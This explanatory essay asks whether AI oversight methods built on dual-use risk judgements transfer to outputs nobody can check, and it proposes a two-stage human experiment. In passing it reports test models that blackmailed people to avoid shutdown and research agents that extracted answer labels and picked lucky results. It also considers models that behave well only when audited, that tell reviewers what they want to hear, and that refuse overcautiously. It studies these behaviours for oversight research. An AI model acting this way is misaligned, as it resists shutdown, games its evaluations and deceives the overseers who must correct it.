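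Another test, similar to the work of a cybersecurity filter, was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. No method that learned from the test's training data, which were 99% or 100% safe, scored above 75%. A method trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Transfer can therefore be surprisingly good, but it would have been hard to predict when.

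The methods also failed to detect questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions. A good method should have marked the opinions as uncertain, but every method gave them about the same confidence as the mathematics. Combining several methods helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the problems.

A company's limit for acceptable risk is partly a matter of values, so a model may have no correct limit to draw out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Without the rule in its prompt, the method did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems.

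Canavan and colleagues used fairly old models, did not test weak-to-strong methods, and describe some of their data as unrealistic, so their results don't rule out a transferable judge. But the results do show that good scores on ordinary benchmarks can be misleading, and that without correct labels a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### When models outscore the specialists

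As models improve, questions that experts now check can start to become uncheckable. Models already outscore most virologists on written questions about failed experiments. Once models outscore most specialists in a subject, the specialists' judgments become a worse guide to whether a model is right.

Errors in the answer key do more harm when the model is more accurate than the specialist who wrote the key. Suppose a specialist is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a model on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. Scored against the specialist's answers, the model will look only 77% accurate. Training on these scores would reward the model for learning the specialist's mistakes.

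Agreement among people would not necessarily reveal the problem. In one task from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, at which models are far better than people, five annotators produced labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples and 53.8% accurate on another set. A company that checked only consistency would have missed these errors.

Some answers will stay checkable longer than others. An experiment can still show whether a laboratory method works, even if no specialist could have devised it, and anyone with the right equipment can test whether a program runs. People can sometimes follow an explanation they could not have produced. But an estimate of uplift often depends on specialists' forecasts of what an attacker could do. If a model is better than those specialists at the relevant biology and its forecast differs from theirs, nobody may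 be able to tell whether the difference is an improvement or an error.

Comparisons with specialists are therefore most useful while the specialists still know more than the model. Once they don't, researchers can keep using weaker models, but the results may not apply to stronger ones. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about alignment, where people can reliably test solutions only on models weaker than themselves.

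### What an institution can reuse

Much of what a company learns from dual-use work applies only to one subject. A virologist has no special ability to judge research on scheming, and a list of restricted hacking techniques won't help anyone assess whether a model is honest. The more general skills include collecting independent ratings before a discussion, writing criteria that outsiders can criticise, and giving auditors enough access to find mistakes.

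There is little direct evidence on whether these skills carry over, but Anthropic's two projects with automated researchers offer a small example. In the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic learned that agents would extract the correct labels and select lucky results. In the later project, it had another model read about 1,600 transcripts for signs of cheating, and the model found attempts in 39. That project dealt with jailbreaks as well as deception, so one team could use much the same system for refusals and other alignment problems. However, both projects measured success with benchmarks, so they don't show that these safeguards would work without them.

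Laws on discrimination or the misuse of image generators can define harm and give people ways to seek redress. Casper hopes the resulting bureaucracy could also make it harder to release dangerous systems. Regulators would not have to judge an uncheckable output themselves, because they could demand evidence or delay a release when the evidence was weak.

Institutions could also keep habits that no longer suit the task. A company used to relying on a panel of specialists might also use one for a safety assessment, where the specialists' agreement would be much weaker evidence. An auditor can learn a lot about refusals by sending a model the same requests every month, but a misaligned model that recognised the audit could behave well while being tested. Experienced staff are useful only if they know which parts of their experience depended on someone being able to check the answer.

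### Does refusal work count as alignment?

Christiano feared that overcautious chatbots would give alignment a bad name, but he accepted in 2022 that applying alignment methods to existing systems could provide a basis for research that later helps prevent an AI takeover. Casper quotes him on this point and wants researchers to emphasise it. Casper thinks safety researchers who dismiss near-term problems cause more backlash than overcautious models do. A reader replied that many people who build AI regard near-term safety advocates as scolds, so keeping alignment separate from near-term safety might win more support.

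Christiano and Casper disagree less about the technical work than about how to present it. A method for making models follow instructions could help make both chatbots polite and a superintelligence safe, even if the public should not mistake one achievement for the other.

Some recent measures of alignment include refusals. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) counts compliance with written specifications as one way more capable models have become better aligned. But it says this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes, and that resistance to adversarial attacks remains an unsolved problem. Anthropic lists jailbreaks alongside deception, but acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

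Leike gives the optimistic case for this kind of work. In tests, earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training examples and rewards aimed at such behaviour, and Leike says the rate has stayed at essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that developers can often correct bad behaviour once they can recognise it. But Leike says researchers are working "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

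Others who are fairly positive about current models also think the hardest part is still unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but he expected a lot to start breaking down once models far exceeded human ability.

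Leike's plan avoids facing that problem directly. Developers would build an AI about as good as people at alignment research, check its work while they could still understand it, and let it work out how to align something smarter. If a judgement were too fuzzy to automate, they could have models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Carlsmith similarly hopes that automating the parts of alignment research that experiments can test would help with the parts they can't.

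A commenter on Leike's post objects that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all make the same ones. Repeating an experiment would remove chance errors but not a shared misunderstanding. Bowkis and colleagues add that even routine work requires many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation, so developers can't easily separate the fuzzy parts and check only those.

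Refusal work is therefore relevant to alignment when developers learn from it how to make a model follow a rule reliably, especially under attack. It is less relevant to judging outputs no one can check, because a developer can often score a refusal without knowing why the model refused. The user doesn't get the dangerous information whether the model refused because it recognised the danger or because it has learned what reviewers want to see. The reason matters much more when a model assesses the safety of its successor, because a model that writes what reviewers want to see will call a dangerous successor safe if they expect that answer.

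## What experiment would show whether the methods transfer?

To test whether an oversight method transfers, researchers could develop it on dual-use cases and then try it, unchanged, on a different kind of task that people could not judge at the time. The two-stage design below is a hypothetical example built from published proposals, mainly by Bowkis and colleagues.

### Stage one: non-experts and a specialist panel

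In stage one, non-experts judge whether a model's answer would give material help to a particular kind of person. The cases use harmless stand-ins, which specialists vet in advance. For example, participants might judge how much an answer would help someone with one college biology course grow a safe bacterium, compared with searching the internet. An AI model also gives a verdict on each case, which is sometimes wrong.

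One group of participants works unaided, and another uses the oversight method, such as reading a critique of the model's verdict. A panel of specialists judges the same cases but never advises the participants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) divides the roles in the same way.

Researchers can then calculate the performance gap recovered, as in weak-to-strong experiments but with people in place of the models:

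*performance gap recovered = (aided − unaided) / (expert − unaided)*

If unaided participants are right 55% of the time, aided participants 70% and specialists 85%, the result is (70 − 55) / (85 − 55), or 0.5, which means the method closed half the gap between unaided participants and specialists. A negative result means the method made participants less accurate, which does happen. In one experiment with distorted images, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found that strong models did worse than their weak teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

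The measure works only if specialists clearly outscore unaided participants. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls it invalid when the weaker party beats the supposed ceiling. A tiny gap is nearly as bad. If specialists scored 57% and unaided participants 55%, a one-point gain would count as closing half the gap. Researchers could use a pilot study to find and exclude subject areas where specialists barely beat non-experts.

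Participants who close half the gap by scoring 70% may still do worse than if they had always accepted the model's verdicts. If those verdicts are right 75% of the time, accepting all of them would close two-thirds of the gap. Recchia and colleagues made this comparison exact by choosing questions so that the model was wrong on one of the four each participant saw. Stage one could do the same.

### Scoring against specialists who disagree

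The formula treats the specialists' verdict as the truth, but specialists often disagree about dual-use risk. Suppose they all agree on half of the cases, 80% of them agree on another 30%, and 60% agree on the remaining 20%. Someone who always gave the majority's verdict would match a randomly chosen specialist only 86% of the time, and nobody could do better. Ignoring this limit makes a method look worse than it is. In the earlier example, replacing the specialists' 85% with 100% would cut the share of the gap recovered from 0.5 to 0.33.

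Disputed labels matter even in ordinary content policy. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined classifiers for toxic comments, which had scored as high as 0.95. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The paper found that even a classifier that matched every combined label would score only 0.73 when its predictions were compared with individual raters' settled opinions.

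Researchers could score participants against the majority label, against the full distribution of the specialists' ratings, or only on cases where the specialists agree. The choice can change which method scores higher. Suppose people using method A give the majority's verdict on 90% of the unanimous cases, 60% of the cases where specialists split 80–20, and 40% of those where they split 60–40, while people using method B do so on 80%, 80% and 70%. Method A would then score higher only on the unanimous cases.

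| Scoring | Method A | Method B | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 71% | 78% | 100% |
| Agreement with a random specialist | 71.4% | 71.2% | 86% |
| Unanimous cases only | 90% | 80% | 100% |

Method B wins by seven points on majority labels, A wins by ten on unanimous cases, and they are almost equal on the full distribution. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found similar reversals among AI judges of toxic comments. Common ways of choosing a judge picked one that performed up to 34% worse than the one picked by the paper's alternatives.

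In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one person's rating differed from the decision of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item helped more than any other change they tried. They also recommend letting raters say that more than one answer is reasonable, so a specialist could mark a case as defensible either way. Asking specialists about some cases twice, as Gordon and colleagues suggest, would help separate careless slips from real differences of opinion.

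The full distribution is probably the best main measure, since it doesn't treat a 60–40 split as a settled answer. Unanimous cases are a good test of whether participants can spot a clear mistake, but they leave out the many borderline judgements in a safety assessment. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the data, or they could pick whichever one favours their method.

### Stage two: research with a known ending

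The second stage would use research completed after the model's training data ended, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Participants would read a proposed experiment and a model's argument about how it would turn out, then judge the argument without seeing the result. More material would be available for older models, because more research has appeared since their training data ended.

Experts also do poorly on some of these questions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked researchers which of two ideas in their own area of language research had worked better. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 prediction tasks from experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and experts got about 20% right.

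Tasks like these are more like uncheckable outputs than dual-use cases are, because no expert could have reliably given the right verdict when it was needed. They also leave little or no gap between experts and non-experts to recover, so stage two should score participants against the actual outcomes and ask how confident they are in each verdict. The experts tested by Sehwag and colleagues were right about 5% of the time on results they thought hardest to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they thought most predictable. A method that taught people which of their verdicts to trust would be useful even if their average accuracy hardly rose.

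The experiment must keep the answers hidden from participants, which is difficult if they can search the web. *ForecastGym* (2026) ran web searches on 60 questions after the events had happened. Depending on the search tool, the results revealed the answers to 73–90% of the questions without date filters and 43–92% with them. Search results saved before the events revealed 10%. Participants should therefore work offline from documents saved in advance, or judge experiments that are still running.

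Researchers also have to freeze the method, including its instructions, models and permitted critique length, before stage two begins. Wen and colleagues used a looser rule when they moved methods from chat data to mathematics and programming, allowing changes to numerical settings but not to the method itself. Adjusting those settings requires scores, which nobody judging an uncheckable output would have.

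Some of the arguments should contain planted errors. One such error could be an experiment whose comparison leaves out the thing it is meant to test. *rTaste* (2026), an evaluation of research judgement in AI agents, gives this as an example of a design that cannot answer its question. Researchers should score whether participants find the error itself, as *FindTheFlaws* allows. They should also count how many sound arguments participants reject, because someone who rejects every argument will reject all the flawed ones. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so they can't replace the main test.

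### A comparison with mathematics

If a method developed on dual-use cases succeeds in stage two, one developed on something else might have done just as well. To test whether dual-use work in particular helps, another group should use a method developed on mathematics or programming, and ideally a further group should use one developed on ordinary content policy. Each method's developers should have the same models, time and number of trial runs.

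The comparison method could be the single-critique procedure that Elasky and colleagues tested on programming and logic problems. They also propose checking, before using critiques, that the critic is good enough and the judge careful enough for critiques to help. Running this check for each method would produce a prediction that stage two could test.

The result is hard to predict. Kenton and colleagues warn that their findings on mathematics may not hold where correctness is ambiguous or depends on values, because a judge may find it much harder there to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Dual-use cases have this ambiguity, so working on them might prepare a method better than mathematics would. But disputed labels make it harder for developers to see which version of a method works.

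Several teams should develop methods on each subject, because methods from the same subject can transfer very differently. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues moved two ideas from chat data to mathematics and programming. One recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the other recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made programming worse. If the experiment compared only one method from dual-use cases with one from mathematics, such a difference could look like an effect of the subject.

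### How many judgements?

The usual approximation for comparing two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *n* is the number of independent judgements in each group. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 70% from 60%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 judgements.

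Halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out. Telling 70% from 65% would take about 1,370 judgements per group. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants who read arguments for both answers scored 73% and the others scored 69%, with 384 judgements in each group. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 2,000 per group, so the experiment could easily have missed one.

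Judgements by the same person tend to be correlated. If each participant judges four cases and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the number of judgements required rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1, or 1.3. Each group then needs about 460 judgements from 115 people. Repeated judgements of the same case cause a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for repeated sampling of the same item. Offsetting a threefold increase would take nine times as much data. A few hundred different cases would therefore be much better than twenty cases that everyone judges.

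The participants would cost less than the tasks. Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16 for a four-question session, or about £2,100 for a group of 115. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on their 405 tasks, or about $830 and 18 hours per task.

### Existing studies and a call for research

The closest human experiment on transfer is in Carro and colleagues' study, where people answered a question related to the one they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues describe the gain of about eight points as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance. Both questions also came from the same topic, so they were much more closely related than virology and alignment research are.

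Anthropic tested transfer between less similar tasks, from chat to mathematics, but used weak models in place of people. In later work on safety benchmarks, Anthropic found that methods for reducing failures such as deception and jailbreaks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on. This is evidence that the methods transfer between models, but not that they transfer from dual-use judgement to another task.

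The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, has asked for some of the missing material. Its call *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* requests problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems and that larger models handle no better, or even worse, than smaller ones. It also requests a validated test of research advice whose scores don't simply follow general progress in AI. A good set of stage-two tasks could meet either request, but the call doesn't ask anyone to compare methods developed on dual-use cases with methods developed on other subjects.

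A given set of tasks may become less useful as models improve. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well models predict the scores of proposed machine-learning experiments. The models had already closed half the gap between a simple baseline's error and the error no forecaster could avoid, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. As models get better at such predictions, people will find it harder to do better than simply trusting the models.

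### Which results would count

The table shows four possible patterns of accuracy in stage two, with invented figures.

| Unaided | Trusting the model | Method from mathematics | Method from dual-use cases | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% | Dual-use work helped in particular |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% | Both methods transferred, with no sign that dual-use work added anything |
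| 50% | 60% | 51% | 51% | Neither method transferred |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 70% | Dual-use work helped, but people should have trusted the model |

The strongest evidence for transfer would be several methods from dual-use work beating both the mathematics methods and simple trust, with participants catching more planted errors without rejecting more sound arguments. The clearest evidence against it would be a group of methods that closed much of the gap in stage one but did no better than unaided judgement in stage two. A tie between dual-use and mathematics methods would be harder to interpret, because the experiment could miss a modest advantage for dual-use work. With 350 judgements per group and both scores near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way.

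Even a clear success would cover only questions that someone could eventually answer, and questions that research never settles may be difficult for different reasons. Participants in stage two also judge one experiment at a time, whereas a safety assessment combines many related pieces of evidence. And a scheming model might argue honestly in the experiment but dishonestly about its own successor, and planted errors would not reveal this.
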